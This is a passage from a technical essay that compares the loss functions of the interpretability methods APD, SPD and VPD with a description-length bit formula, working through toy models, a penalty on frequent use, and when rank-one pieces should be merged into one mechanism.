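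In practice $k$ is an average over a batch, the group of inputs that the method processes in one training step. For the toy model with five features, Braun and colleagues set it to 0.211 with batches of 2,048 inputs, which allows 432 component activations per batch. APD activates the 432 strongest pairings of a component with an input, so some inputs get several active components and many get none. Each feature is present with probability 0.05, so a batch contains about 512 feature occurrences, and 432 activations are enough for roughly five in six of them.

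For some models, APD also trains the second run to reproduce some of the network's hidden activations, because the components might otherwise reach the right output by a different computation. But the second run shouldn't have to match every hidden activation. Unused components add noise to the network's activations that later nonlinearities remove, and a run without those components should lack that noise. Braun and colleagues leave open how to balance these two concerns, and the bit formula has no term that would determine the balance.

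### APD: a smooth stand-in for rank

The rank term becomes a sum over singular values,

$$R(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\;\sum_{l}\sum_{m} \lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}, \qquad 0 < p < 1,$$

where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in matrix $l$. This is a power of the Schatten quasi-norm. As $p$ approaches zero, every non-zero term approaches 1 and the sum approaches the rank. At $p = 0.5$, singular values of 1 and 0.01 give 1.1, and 1 and 0.0001 give 1.01, so the penalty falls smoothly as the second direction fades. (Computing singular values for every component at every step would be slow. APD stores each matrix as a sum of outer products $uv^\top$ and uses the product of the lengths of $u$ and $v$ instead, which training pushes towards the true singular values.)

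Unlike rank, this sum depends on how large the weights are. Shrinking a component by 10 per cent leaves its rank and its length in bits unchanged, but at $p = 0.5$ it lowers the penalty by about 5 per cent. The penalty therefore always puts some pressure on the active components to shrink.

The complete loss for an input is

$$F + \beta\,M(x) + \alpha\,R(x),$$

where the faithfulness loss $F$ is the sum of the squared differences between the original weights and the summed components. The coefficients are those of the idealised loss, in which $\beta$ stands for $\log_2 C$ and $\alpha$ for the bits of precision per number. In the running example the two would be 10 and 8. But $\beta$ now multiplies an output error, and no term contains a count for the 10 bits to multiply. Nor does $\alpha$ multiply a whole number of ranks. Both have become settings that the experimenter adjusts until the decomposition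 looks right.

Braun and colleagues also describe a variant that follows the bit formula term by term. It replaces the count with $\sum_c |A_c(x)|^{p_1}$ and weights each component's share of the rank penalty by the same power of its attribution, so nobody has to choose $k$. It worked less well in early trials, "for unknown reasons", and they did not explore it thoroughly. Unlike the count, the sum that replaces it depends on the size of each attribution. At $p_1 = 0.5$, an attribution of 4 adds twice as much as an attribution of 1, although each takes one index in the message.

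### SPD: random removals and a penalty on importance

An APD component is a full set of weights, so a thousand components for a network of 67 million weights would take 67 billion numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this in SPD by learning only rank-one subcomponents of single matrices,

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c} u^l_c\, (v^l_c)^\top,$$

and there may be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. The faithfulness loss is the same as before, apart from an average over the weights. The rank penalty disappears, because every piece has rank one by construction.

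SPD also drops the attributions. Instead, each subcomponent gets its own small network, usually with 16 hidden neurons in the toy experiments, that predicts the subcomponent's causal importance $g_c(x)$. The network's only input is the product $v_c \cdot a$, which measures how strongly the incoming activations $a$ point along the direction that the subcomponent reads. A hard sigmoid cuts off outputs below 0 and above 1, so an importance can be exactly 0 or 1, whereas an ordinary sigmoid would only approach those values.

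At every training step, SPD draws a multiplier (a "mask") for each subcomponent uniformly between its importance $g_c$ and 1, runs the network with the masked subcomponents, and compares the output with the original. A subcomponent with importance 0 therefore has half its strength on average. One draw per step was enough. The gradient of the error passes through the masks to the importances, so SPD learns which subcomponents it can safely remove. A second, less noisy version of the loss masks one matrix at a time. It has nearly the same optimum, because leaving the other matrices intact is one of the draws the first version allows.

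These losses alone would be perfectly satisfied with an importance of 1 for everything. SPD therefore adds a penalty,

$$\beta_3 \sum_{l}\sum_{c} |g^l_c(x)|^p, \qquad p > 0.$$

A piece that adds an amount $s$ to a single output shows how the two pressures settle. With a mask between $g$ and 1, the expected squared error is $s^2(1-g)^2/3$. At $p = 1$, the error plus the penalty is smallest at

$$g = 1 - \frac{3\beta_3}{2s^2},$$

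or at zero if this is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues use $\beta_3 = 0.003$ and $p = 1$ for the toy model with five features. With those values, a piece that contributes 1 gets an importance of 0.9955, and a piece that contributes less than about 0.067 gets zero. The coefficient decides how much a piece has to matter before it goes on the list.

### When the penalty is proportional to bits

If every importance is exactly 0 or 1, then $g^p = g$ for any positive $p$, and the penalty is $\beta_3$ times the number of active subcomponents. From there it is a short step to bits. Since every piece has rank one and lies in one matrix, the bit formula for $n(x)$ active pieces out of $C$ in the whole network reduces to

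$$L(x) = n(x)\,\big(\log_2 C + \alpha\big).$$

Minimising the count therefore minimises the bits, and SPD does not need APD's separate treatment of rank. No piece in SPD has a rank above one, so the question of whether a rank-two component needs one number or two does not arise.

This holds only if the subcomponents stay ungrouped. SPD represents a mechanism of rank $r$ as $r$ subcomponents, which take $r$ indices, whereas a single component would take one. Grouping the subcomponents after training removes the extra indices, but training has already selected them by their number. Suppose a network allowed two accounts of the same input, one with a single mechanism of rank five and another with four unrelated subcomponents. At 10 bits per index and 8 per number, the first takes 50 bits once grouped and the second takes 72. SPD's penalty is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so training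 would favor the longer message.

Bushnaq and colleagues raise the related worry that whether a piece matters can depend on what happens in later layers, about which $v_c \cdot a$ carries little information. An importance function without that information has to list the piece in case it matters. In their paper on VPD, they replace the small separate networks with one transformer that receives activations from all layers.

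Importances between 0 and 1 also loosen the link with bits. In the message, an entry is either there or not, but an importance of 0.01 adds about 0.25 to the penalty at $p = 0.3$ and only 0.0001 at $p = 2$. A large $p$ gives training little reason to remove such remnants. In the single-output example, $p = 2$ leads to

$$g = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 3\beta_3},$$

which is never exactly zero for a piece that contributes anything. Counting every non-zero importance would then make the list look longer than it needs to be. Some of this seems to happen in the language model that VPD decomposes: leaving out the pieces with importances of 0.1 or less raises its loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

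### Why a power above 1 still works

Sparse autoencoders that penalise the $p$-th power of feature strengths usually keep $p$ at 1 or below. With $p = 2$, a feature of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten copies at strength 0.1 produce the same activation and add only $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. Splitting the feature into more copies would always lower the penalty further. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless use $p = 2$ in most of their SPD experiments, and it keeps the importances low.

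Their explanation is that importance measures how necessary a piece is, not how strong it is. If a necessary piece is split in half, both halves are still necessary, because removing either one removes half of the contribution. Both importances stay close to 1, so the penalty roughly doubles.

The argument holds only if the coefficient is low enough to keep importances near 1. In the single-output example, splitting a piece in two lowers the total loss only if $\beta_3$ exceeds about $1.2\,s^2$, and at that value the importance of the undivided piece has already fallen to about 0.2. The toy experiments with $p = 2$ used coefficients of $10^{-4}$ or less. At those values, splitting a piece that contributes more than about 0.01 would not lower the total loss.

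### Features in superposition

Researchers can check a decomposition directly if they already know a network's mechanisms, so both papers use small networks whose structure is reasonably clear. The simplest is the toy model of superposition described earlier, which has one version with 5 features and 2 middle dimensions and another with 40 features and 10 middle dimensions. The expected mechanisms are the columns of the weight matrix $W$, one per feature. Singular value decomposition could not find all five in the smaller version, because $W$ has rank two there and would be split into at most two parts.

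To measure success, the table compares each column of $W$ with the corresponding column of whichever learned component matches its direction best. It shows the cosine of the angle between the two columns and the ratio of their lengths, each averaged over all columns of $W$. Both are 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Measure | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 1.000 |
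| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Length ratio | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Cosine similarity | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Length ratio | 0.935 | 1.010 |

Both methods find the directions. APD succeeded on the smaller model only after Braun and colleagues computed the attributions from the decomposed model instead of the original, a change that did not help elsewhere. SPD started with 20 subcomponents in the smaller model, used five for the five columns and left the other 15 with negligible weights. The result was the same across random starting points.

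APD's components are too short by about 11 and 7 per cent. Sparse autoencoders have a similar fault, known as shrinkage. The components still have to add up to $W$, so whatever is missing from one must be in others. Braun and colleagues suspect that the rank penalty and the output error conflict. The five overlapping features make the network's output noisy, and the active components can reproduce this noise better if each contains a little of the other columns.

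SPD does not penalize the size of the weights, so shrinking them does not lower its loss. Its penalty can lower a piece's importance, but that does little harm. An importance of 0.95 only means that the piece can be reduced by up to 5 per cent without disrupting the network, and the piece keeps its full length. In terms of bits this is better, because neither the index nor the rank of a piece depends on its length.

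### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

The second toy model has 50 neurons but has to compute 100 functions. It should return $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs $x_i$ between $-1$ and 1, and each input is non-zero with probability 0.01. The network uses several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions, which works better than giving 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignoring the rest. Its outputs are approximate. For one of the inputs, it returns about 1.6 where the right answer is 2.

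Braun and colleagues call this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the network's solution depends less on inputs being rare than superposition would require. Success on this model is therefore stronger evidence that a method can separate functions that share neurons than that it can handle computation in superposition.

APD started with 130 components, because some always fall out of use during training, and it found one for each function. Braun and colleagues tested the components by repeatedly removing a random half of them. The error rose sharply when they removed the component for the current input, but otherwise the output hardly changed. The errors varied, however, because some components also contained part of a second function, and removing one of those raised the error whenever the second function's input was present.

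SPD found 100 subcomponents in the matrix that feeds the neurons, one per function, and they match how the network uses its neurons more closely than APD's components do. The count of 100 means little here, because SPD was limited to 100 subcomponents per matrix. The networks with more layers test the count better. In one, 50 neurons in two layers of 25 compute 100 functions, and SPD could use up to 400 subcomponents per matrix. In the other, 51 neurons in three layers compute 102 functions, and the limit was 500. SPD still found one group of subcomponents per function, 100 groups in the first network and 102 in the second.

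Those results are less stable than the ones for superposition and vary with the random starting point. In the two-layer model, the pieces use the neurons slightly more strongly than the network does, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not understand why. APD also handles two layers, though more of its components contain two functions than in the one-layer model, and it struggled with anything deeper. It was especially sensitive to its settings on a two-layer network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand to compute four functions with separate neurons. Small changes led to very different results, and even the best run they show assigned some weights to the wrong component. One cause they suggest is that the rank penalty is too strong for a component with only a few weights in a given layer.

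The one-layer model also shows how much the lack of groups lengthens the message. SPD divides the matrix that leads out of the neurons into 50 pieces that are always active together, whereas APD splits it by function. In SPD's decomposition, an input with one feature therefore activates 51 of the 150 pieces in use. At 8 bits per number, listing these 51 pieces separately takes about 777 bits. Treating the 50 constant pieces as one component of rank 50 reduces the list to two entries and about 421 bits, without changing the network or the pieces.

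### Choosing the number of components in APD

The model with 100 functions also shows what goes wrong if $k$ is slightly off. An average input has $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ non-zero feature, which suggests setting $k = 1$. A batch of 256 inputs can then use 256 components. The number of non-zero features in such a batch averages 256, with a standard deviation of about 16, so roughly half of all batches have more non-zero features than components they can use. APD compensates by putting two functions into one component.

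Braun and colleagues therefore used $k = 1.28$, which allows about 328 active components per batch. This is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average number of active features, so a batch almost never has more active features than the components allowed. An average batch, however, needs about 70 fewer components than the limit, and APD uses the extra ones by dividing some functions among several components. When APD is limited to one component per input, its error is large for a sizeable minority of the functions. At $k = 1$, fewer functions have this large error, but more components contain two complete functions.

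Neither error would lower the average number of bits under the formula. Suppose a function takes one rank in the matrix that leads into the neurons and one in the matrix that leads out. With 130 components and 8 bits per number, its component takes $7 + 16 = 23$ bits. A component that contains two functions takes $7 + 32 = 39$ bits, which is 16 more than necessary when only one of them is in use. It saves 7 bits when both are in use, but when one function is in use, the other is too only one time in a hundred. Dividing a function between two components of the same rank takes 46 bits instead of 23. A method that minimised the formula would make neither error, so both come from setting the count by hand.

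In the two-layer model, Braun and colleagues restricted components to rank one in each matrix. A component could then no longer hold two complete functions, because that would take a higher rank, and functions almost stopped being divided among components, even with $k$ still at 1.28. SPD has this restriction built in. Two unrelated mechanisms can still occasionally add up to a rank-one matrix, a case that VPD's extra penalty addresses.

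### Choosing the penalty in SPD

SPD has no $k$, but it still requires choosing $\beta_3$. In a real network, unused mechanisms have small effects on the output, and $\beta_3$ has to be high enough for training to leave them out anyway. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that if those effects were zero and the calculations were exact, any $\beta_3$ above zero would work, because training would first reproduce the output perfectly and then use as few mechanisms as possible.

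Filan's suggestion of reading a squared error as a likelihood makes it possible to translate the coefficient into bits. Suppose the receiver expects errors in each output to follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. An error of size $e$ then adds $e^2/(2\sigma^2 \ln 2)$ bits to the correction that the sender would have to transmit. In the toy model with five features and 20 subcomponents, each entry in the list takes $\log_2 20 + 8 \approx 12.3$ bits. Minimising the average squared error over the five outputs plus 0.003 per entry is the same as minimising these bits if

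$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{5 \times 0.003}{2 \ln 2 \times 12.3}} \approx 0.03.$$

This is only approximate, because it leaves out the loss that masks one matrix at a time and treats the error under random masks as the error of the list itself. Still, 0.03 is a sensible tolerance for features with values between 0 and 1. So SPD's loss can be read as a number of bits, but that number depends on how much error the receiver accepts.

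In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues choose the coefficient by inspection. They suggest checking that the decomposed network performs almost as well as the original, that its errors are no larger than superposition noise could plausibly cause, that the decomposition correctly recovers mechanisms already known from other evidence, and that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs.

The model with 100 functions shows why these checks are necessary. With a low coefficient, a single input feature activates many subcomponents in the first matrix, while at the right setting it activates one. With a high coefficient, the importances fall far below 1 and the output error rises, as expected from the single-output example. The second matrix also splits from 50 pieces that were always active together into about 100, roughly one for each feature. This looks like feature splitting, in which larger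 feature dictionaries tend to yield finer features for the same computation, although here the cause is a larger penalty, not a larger dictionary.

In the post that announced VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues traced this splitting to a "math bug". A hard sigmoid is flat below zero, so an importance that has fallen to zero no longer receives a gradient and cannot recover. To prevent this, SPD drew its masks using a version with a slight slope below zero. Importances could then become negative, and the resulting masks could reverse a piece's sign. The reasoning was that reversing a piece that does not affect the output should do no harm.

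However, the penalty used a different version of the function, which counts every negative importance as zero, so it did not penalise negative importances. That probably explains the splitting. An unlisted piece normally has half its strength on average, and if training divides one job among many specialised pieces, the unlisted ones add up to a large error. A negative importance reduces their average strength, and an importance of $-1$ would reduce it to zero. Negative importances therefore remove much of the error that discourages splitting, without increasing the penalty. VPD uses a redesigned function. The fall in importances at high coefficients follows from the losses, but the splitting of the second matrix is weak evidence of what a stronger penalty would do under correct masks.

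## Why would a frequently used mechanism cost more bits?

SPD's penalty approximately counts the active pieces, each of which is a rank-one matrix. This doesn't guarantee that each piece is simple, because one rank-one matrix can hold several unrelated circuits, where a circuit is the set of weights that carries out one small computation. VPD therefore adds a penalty on pieces that are active often. Bushnaq and colleagues support this penalty by arguing that the weights of a frequently active piece need more precision, and therefore more bits. Their argument gives the correct form for the penalty only if the same bits are counted again at every use.

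### Two circuits in one outer product

Two outer products add up to a single outer product whenever they share a vector. If both circuits read the same direction $v$, then

$$u_A v^\top + u_B v^\top = (u_A + u_B)\,v^\top,$$

and the same holds if they read different directions but write to the same one. Take $u = (1, -1)$, so that the piece writes to two neurons with opposite signs. An input with $v \cdot a = 2$ sends 2 to the first neuron and $-2$ to the second, and the ReLU leaves 2 and 0. An input with $v \cdot a = -2$ leaves 0 and 2. The first neuron responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones, so if later layers use the two neurons for different purposes, the piece does two jobs that never coincide.

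This piece could easily be split into one part per neuron. On a positive input, scaling down the second part moves its neuron from $-2$ towards 0, and the ReLU returns 0 either way, so that part passes the removal test and can stay off the list. But the split wouldn't lower SPD's penalty, because one piece is active on each input with or without it. If the two circuits sometimes work on the same input, the split would lengthen the list.

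Lee Sharkey noticed that some VPD decompositions contained subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether $v \cdot a$ was strongly positive or strongly negative. Bushnaq and colleagues say this observation helped motivate an extra penalty to encourage simplicity.

### Ping pong superposition

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) gives a cleaner example, a hand-built network with each layer divided into blocks of neurons. The input contains some data and the addresses of two blocks, $i$ and $j$, and the data start in block $i$. At the next layer, the second address adds a large negative bias to every block except $j$. The ReLU then sets those blocks to zero, so the data can only arrive in block $j$. The layer after that sends the data back to block $i$, and the alternation continues through the network. The weights from block $i$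 to block $j$ can be chosen freely for each pair of blocks, so each pair of addresses selects its own circuit. Exactly one circuit is active on each run, and the output has no error.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share their origin or target neurons, and the eight circuits in a group add up to a matrix that still has rank one. In the simplest picture, each side has eight blocks of one neuron each. The weights between them form an 8-by-8 matrix in which every entry is a separate circuit. Each column holds the eight weights that leave one neuron and is a single outer product.

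So eight pieces can replace 64. With either dictionary, one rank-one piece is active on each run, and SPD's penalty is the same. The bit formula of Braun and colleagues gives a shorter description with the coarse dictionary. At 8 bits of state, an entry takes $3 + 8 = 11$ bits with eight pieces and $6 + 8 = 14$ with 64, because a larger dictionary needs longer labels. Yet each coarse piece contains seven circuits irrelevant to the current input. Noise can't explain this, because the network has none.

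Bushnaq and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not report training VPD on the construction, which is also an extreme case. Gibson says that the construction does not carry over directly to networks in which several circuits are active at once, as they are in any language model. The algebra of shared vectors does carry over.

### A penalty that grows with use

VPD computes its penalty over a batch of 64 passages with 512 tokens each, which makes $M = 32{,}768$ positions. For each subcomponent $c$, let

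$$s_c = \sum_{x} |g_c(x)|^p$$

be the sum of its causal importances over those positions, each raised to the power $p$. If every importance is 0 or 1, then $s_c$ is simply the number of positions at which the piece is active, or its number of uses. SPD's penalty corresponds to $\frac{1}{M}\sum_c s_c$. The new term, the frequency-minimality loss, is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

Bushnaq and colleagues give the new term half the weight of the old one, so the two together come to

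$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_c s_c\,\Big[1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+s_c)\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the penalty for each use of a piece. It is 1.5 if the piece is active at one position in the batch, 6.0 if it is active at 1,024 positions, and 8.5 if it is always active.

Halving a piece's uses lowers the penalty per use by about 0.5, which favors splitting. Suppose a piece is active at 1,024 positions and contains two circuits, each used at a different half of those positions. Its total penalty, before dividing by $M$, is about 6,145. Two separate pieces with 512 uses each total about 5,633, or 8 per cent less. If the circuits still have 512 uses each but sometimes coincide, splitting lowers the total as long as they overlap at no more than about 75 positions. Beyond that, the extra entries outweigh the lower penalty per use.

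Splitting a mechanism that really is a single thing does not lower the loss, because both halves would still be necessary wherever the original was. Training also cannot assign half of the inputs to one copy of the mechanism and the rest to another, because the copy not listed for a given input would fail the removal test.

Circuits must also occur often enough for splitting to be rewarded. If a piece is active only once in a batch, the penalty is 1.5 whichever circuit activated it, so splitting the piece would not lower the penalty. There is therefore almost no incentive to separate circuits that occur much less often than once in 32,768 positions.

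### The argument from rounding error

Why should the price rise with the logarithm of use? Bushnaq and colleagues answer with a calculation about precision. A computer stores the weights of a subcomponent with finitely many bits, so the stored version differs slightly from the ideal one. Every extra bit halves the rounding step. With $b$ bits, the size of the error is therefore about

$$\delta \approx a_1 2^{-b},$$

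where $a_1$ is a constant. The error changes the network's output by some amount wherever the piece is active. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and assume that for small errors it behaves like $a_2\delta^n$, where $a_2$ is another constant and $n$ is a whole number. If the piece has $N$ uses, the damage adds up to $N a_2 \delta^n$. Keeping that total below an allowance $\epsilon$ requires

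$$N a_2 \big(a_1 2^{-b}\big)^n < \epsilon,$$

and solving for $b$ gives

$$b > \frac{1}{n}\log_2 N + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{a_2}{\epsilon} + \log_2 a_1.$$

Only the first term depends on how often the piece is active. When $n = 1$, doubling the number of uses requires one more bit of precision.

The last step multiplies this precision by the number of uses. Summing over all pieces gives a term proportional to $\sum_c N_c \log_2 N_c$, which has the form of the frequency-minimality loss. The loss adds 1 inside the logarithm for numerical stability.

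The inequality depends on several assumptions. The mildest is that precision is already high enough to keep errors small, so one more bit halves the error and the leading term describes the damage.

The assumption that errors do no harm where the piece is inactive is harder to accept. The removal test only guarantees that the piece can be scaled down on such inputs, but rounding also changes the direction of its vectors. Suppose a piece is inactive because its read direction is at right angles to the activations, so $v \cdot a = 0$. After rounding, $v$ becomes $v + e$, and the product becomes $e \cdot a$, which is usually not zero. A rare piece has many more inactive positions than active ones, so even slight damage at each inactive position could make up most of the total. If the damage were the same at every position, the required precision would not depend on frequency.

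Bushnaq and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that an error of a given size does about the same damage for every piece and at every active position. This assumption is crude, but if some pieces are more sensitive than others, they need additional bits, and the number of bits still depends on $N$.

The precision grows with $\log_2 N$ whether $n$ is 1 or 2. If the unrounded pieces reproduce the original output exactly, the divergence starts at zero, its lowest possible value, and a small error raises it in proportion to $\delta^2$. Then $n = 2$, and a mechanism needs one more bit each time its number of uses quadruples. The decomposition of a real network is never exact, so $n = 1$ is also possible.

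Finally, every piece gets the same allowance $\epsilon$ for its total damage over the batch, no matter how often it is active. This is the assumption that conflicts with how the loss counts bits.

### Paying at every use or paying once

Take $n = 1$, ignore the constant terms, and consider again a piece with 1,024 uses that contains two circuits with 512 uses each.

| | One piece | Two pieces |
|---|---|---|
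| Precision required | 10 bits | 9 bits each |
| Total if paid at every use | $1{,}024 \times 10 = 10{,}240$ | $1{,}024 \times 9 = 9{,}216$ |
| Total if paid once | 10 | 18 |

If the sender has to transmit the precision bits at every use, splitting saves 1,024 bits, one per use. If the sender transmits each piece once, in a dictionary, splitting adds 8 bits. With $n = 2$ these numbers halve, but splitting still saves bits in the first case and adds them in the second. The constant terms don't reduce the total either, because the dictionary would contain them twice after the split.

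So the preference for splitting comes entirely from counting the bits for a piece's precision at every use, which neither kind of receiver requires. A receiver who explains a whole dataset gets the dictionary at the start. Frequently used pieces need higher precision in it, because errors add up over many inputs, but the extra bits are sent only once. (The bit formula leaves out even these.) A receiver without a dictionary, who gets the description of a single input, does need the matrices themselves, but their copy has to be accurate only on that input. So $N = 1$ and $\log_2 N = 0$, however often the network uses the same piece on other inputs.

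One might try to rescue the formula by requiring that the errors in all these separate messages add up to no more than a fixed total. Even then, precision shouldn't rise with frequency. Suppose one piece has 1,024 uses and another has 16, the damage at each use is $2^{-b}$, and the total damage may not exceed 2. Giving each piece an allowance of 1, as the derivation does, leads to 10 bits for the first piece and 4 for the second. Sending those bits at every use takes

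$$1{,}024 \times 10 + 16 \times 4 = 10{,}304 \text{ bits.}$$

Giving both pieces about 9.02 bits causes the same total damage and takes only about 9,383 bits overall. In general, when bits are sent at every use, an additional bit for a frequent piece prevents more damage but also lengthens the message more, in exactly the same proportion. The shortest message therefore uses equal precision for everything, and splitting a piece changes nothing.

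If the sender transmits each piece once, the comparison reverses, and the message takes 14 bits with unequal precision and about 18 with equal precision. Precision that grows with frequency is therefore efficient when each piece is sent once, which is also the arrangement in which splitting takes more bits. The loss combines that precision with the repeated transmissions of the other arrangement, and no single efficient message has the resulting length.

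### Shorter names for frequent pieces

The precision argument also leaves out the labels, which an efficient code would make shorter for frequent pieces. If all pieces together have $T$ uses, the ideal label for a piece with $N$ of them takes $\log_2(T/N)$ bits. That is one bit less whenever $N$ doubles. Precision at $n = 1$ takes one bit more. Adding the two gives

$$\log_2\frac{T}{N} + \log_2 N = \log_2 T,$$

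which is the same for every piece, however often it is active.

For example, let $T = 2^{20}$. The undivided piece, with 1,024 uses, needs a 10-bit label and 10 bits of precision. After the split, each piece needs an 11-bit label and 9 bits of precision. Both add up to 20 bits per use, because the extra label bit, which identifies the active circuit, cancels the bit saved on precision. With $n = 2$, the undivided piece takes 15 bits per use and the split pieces take 15.5.

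VPD's loss doesn't include this extra bit because its plain count treats all labels as equally long, and the size of the dictionary is fixed before training. A full account in bits would therefore favor splitting even less than the calculation based on precision alone suggests, even if one accepts that bits should be counted at every use.

### What the loss has going for it

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the form of the penalty as "largely motivated by empirical iteration" and offer the argument about precision only as some theoretical support. Lucius Bushnaq arrived at this form through experiments and discussions with Linda Linsefors and others outside the team. In their discussion of description length, Bushnaq and colleagues call the rank constraint and the frequency penalty one possible set of proxies for computational simplicity, and see no reason to think they are the best.

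Frequency is a reasonable proxy because a piece that contains several circuits is active whenever any of them is, so a high frequency suggests that a piece may contain several circuits. Any penalty that more than doubles when use doubles would discourage such pieces. For instance, raising $s_c$ to the power 1.1 gives 2,048 for the piece with 1,024 uses and about 1,911 in total for its two halves. The logarithm is a mild choice among many, and the ping pong example gives no reason to prefer it.

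Some simple mechanisms are active almost everywhere, so frequent use doesn't always mean that a subcomponent combines several rarer circuits. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second attention layer together direct attention to the previous token. They are causally important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, respectively. Nothing suggests that either contains a collection of rarer circuits, yet each use of them adds nearly the maximum amount to the penalty. Splitting them can't lower that amount, so the only way to reduce the penalty is to lower their causal importances. Using a subcomponent at one more position adds about 9.2 to the sum if it is active everywhere else, compared with 1.5 if it is active nowhere else. A frequent mechanism therefore has to matter more at a given position to stay on the list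 of mechanisms used there, and the list will tend to omit weak contributions from widely used mechanisms.

### Setting the weight

A recommended starting point is to give the frequency term half the weight of the plain count. In the language model, the coefficients were $1 \times 10^{-4}$ for the frequency term and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for the count. Bushnaq and colleagues report that if the frequency coefficient is too low, training tends to produce fewer pieces, each with several unrelated roles. Raising it shortens the whole list, so the coefficient of the plain count may have to be lowered.

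That interaction is stronger than the ratio of one half suggests. Let $f = s_c/M$ be the fraction of positions at which a piece is active. Because $\log_2 M = 15$, the price of one use is approximately

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(fM) = 8.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 f.$$

Of the 8.5, 1 comes from the plain count. The other 7.5 comes from the frequency term but applies to all pieces equally, so it acts as a further penalty on the count. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that this part can be absorbed into the plain count, and at this batch size it is larger than the plain count itself. At the end of training, the combined penalty was 1,102 per position. An average of 205 pieces were active, so the plain count contributed at most about 205 of that, and the frequency term contributed at least four fifths.

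The 7.5 also depends on the batch size. Doubling the batch adds 0.5 to the penalty for each use, but a description length shouldn't change when the network and the text stay the same. Someone using these settings with a different batch size would have to adjust the coefficients to get the same decomposition.

### From a power of 2 to a power of 0.4

Like SPD's penalty, both terms come closer to a count when the power $p$ is small, but Bushnaq and colleagues found in their work on SPD that training is much easier when $p$ is larger. VPD therefore lowers $p$ linearly from 2.0 to 0.4 over the whole run, which they call p-annealing.

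An importance of 0.1 counts as 0.01 of a use at the start and as 0.4 of a use at the end. The frequency term changes too, because $s_c$ also appears inside the logarithm. If a piece kept an importance of 0.1 at 1,000 positions throughout, its $s_c$ would rise from 10 to about 398, and its penalty from 27 to about 2,120.

In practice the importances change during training. For the first 250,000 of the 400,000 steps, $p$ is above 1 and the penalty does little to remove small importances. After that, the penalty is steepest near zero, which pushes them the rest of the way down. The number of active pieces therefore starts high and falls steadily, so Bushnaq and colleagues advise against judging a run by that number early on. They recommend adjusting the coefficients and leaving the schedule alone.

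### Evidence from trained models

There is little direct evidence of how much the frequency term contributes. Bushnaq and colleagues list a control run without the adversarial loss but none without the frequency term, so the main support for including it is their experience tuning it.

Results on a larger model are less encouraging for VPD as a whole. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model four examples on which a piece was active and one example from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 20 per cent of the time for VPD's pieces, no better than guessing, and 62 per cent of the time for pieces from their own method, which ties each piece to a feature of the activations. VPD's pieces also overlapped heavily: on average, two pieces were both active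 on 44 per cent of the tokens that activated at least one of them, compared with 3 per cent for the other method.

The roles of these pieces were neither narrow nor separate, although a penalty on frequent use is supposed to make them both. But the experiment does not isolate the penalty's effect. Both scores improved when Cao and colleagues also trained VPD's pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which suggests part of the problem was the weak training signal from the network's final output.

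## When should several rank-one pieces be counted as one mechanism?

VPD's penalties apply to rank-one pieces, and its training does not group them into mechanisms. If a mechanism has rank two or spans several layers, someone has to assemble it afterwards. The bit formula of Braun and colleagues implies that two pieces should be merged if they are active together often enough, with the threshold depending on $\alpha$.

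### The break-even point

Suppose two rank-one pieces are active on fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of all inputs, and both are active on a fraction $q$. As separate components, they take an average of

$$(p_1 + p_2)(\log_2 C + \alpha)$$

bits per input. Merging them gives a component of rank two that is active whenever either piece is, and takes

$$(p_1 + p_2 - q)(\log_2 C + 2\alpha)$$

bits. The second number is smaller when

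$$\frac{q}{p_1 + p_2} > \frac{\alpha}{\log_2 C + 2\alpha}.$$

Merging two pieces saves one index, or $\log_2 C$ bits, on each input where both are active, but adds $\alpha$ bits for the rank of the inactive piece on each input where only one is. With $C = 1{,}024$ and $\alpha = 8$, it saves 10 bits in the first case and adds 8 in the second. If the pieces are equally frequent, merging reduces the total description length only when the second is active on more than about 62 per cent of the inputs that activate the first.

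That is the same as both being active on more than 44 per cent of the inputs that activate at least one of them. By coincidence, Cao and colleagues measured the same average overlap between VPD's pieces in Gemma-2-2B, so a pair with average overlap would break even with these settings.

Two pieces can fail the test even if one is never active without the other. Suppose the first piece is active on a tenth of inputs and its partner on half, including that tenth. Merging them saves 10 bits on the tenth where both are active but adds 8 bits on the two fifths where only the partner is, so the average message becomes 2.2 bits longer.

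Merging large components requires more co-activation than merging small ones, because more rank sits idle when only one of them is needed. For two equally frequent components with a combined rank of $R$, the 62 per cent threshold becomes $\alpha R / (\log_2 C + \alpha R)$. Adding a tenth piece to a component of rank nine therefore requires a co-activation of 89 per cent.

### How α sets the number of mechanisms

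For two equally frequent pieces and a dictionary of 1,024, the required co-activation rises with $\alpha$ as follows.

| $\alpha$ | Share of one piece's inputs on which the other must also be active |
|---|---|
| 0 | any overlap |
| 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 16 | 76% |
| 100 | 95% |

At $\alpha = 0$, all the pieces merge, even those that are never active together, because a smaller dictionary has shorter labels. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, only pieces that are always active together stay merged.

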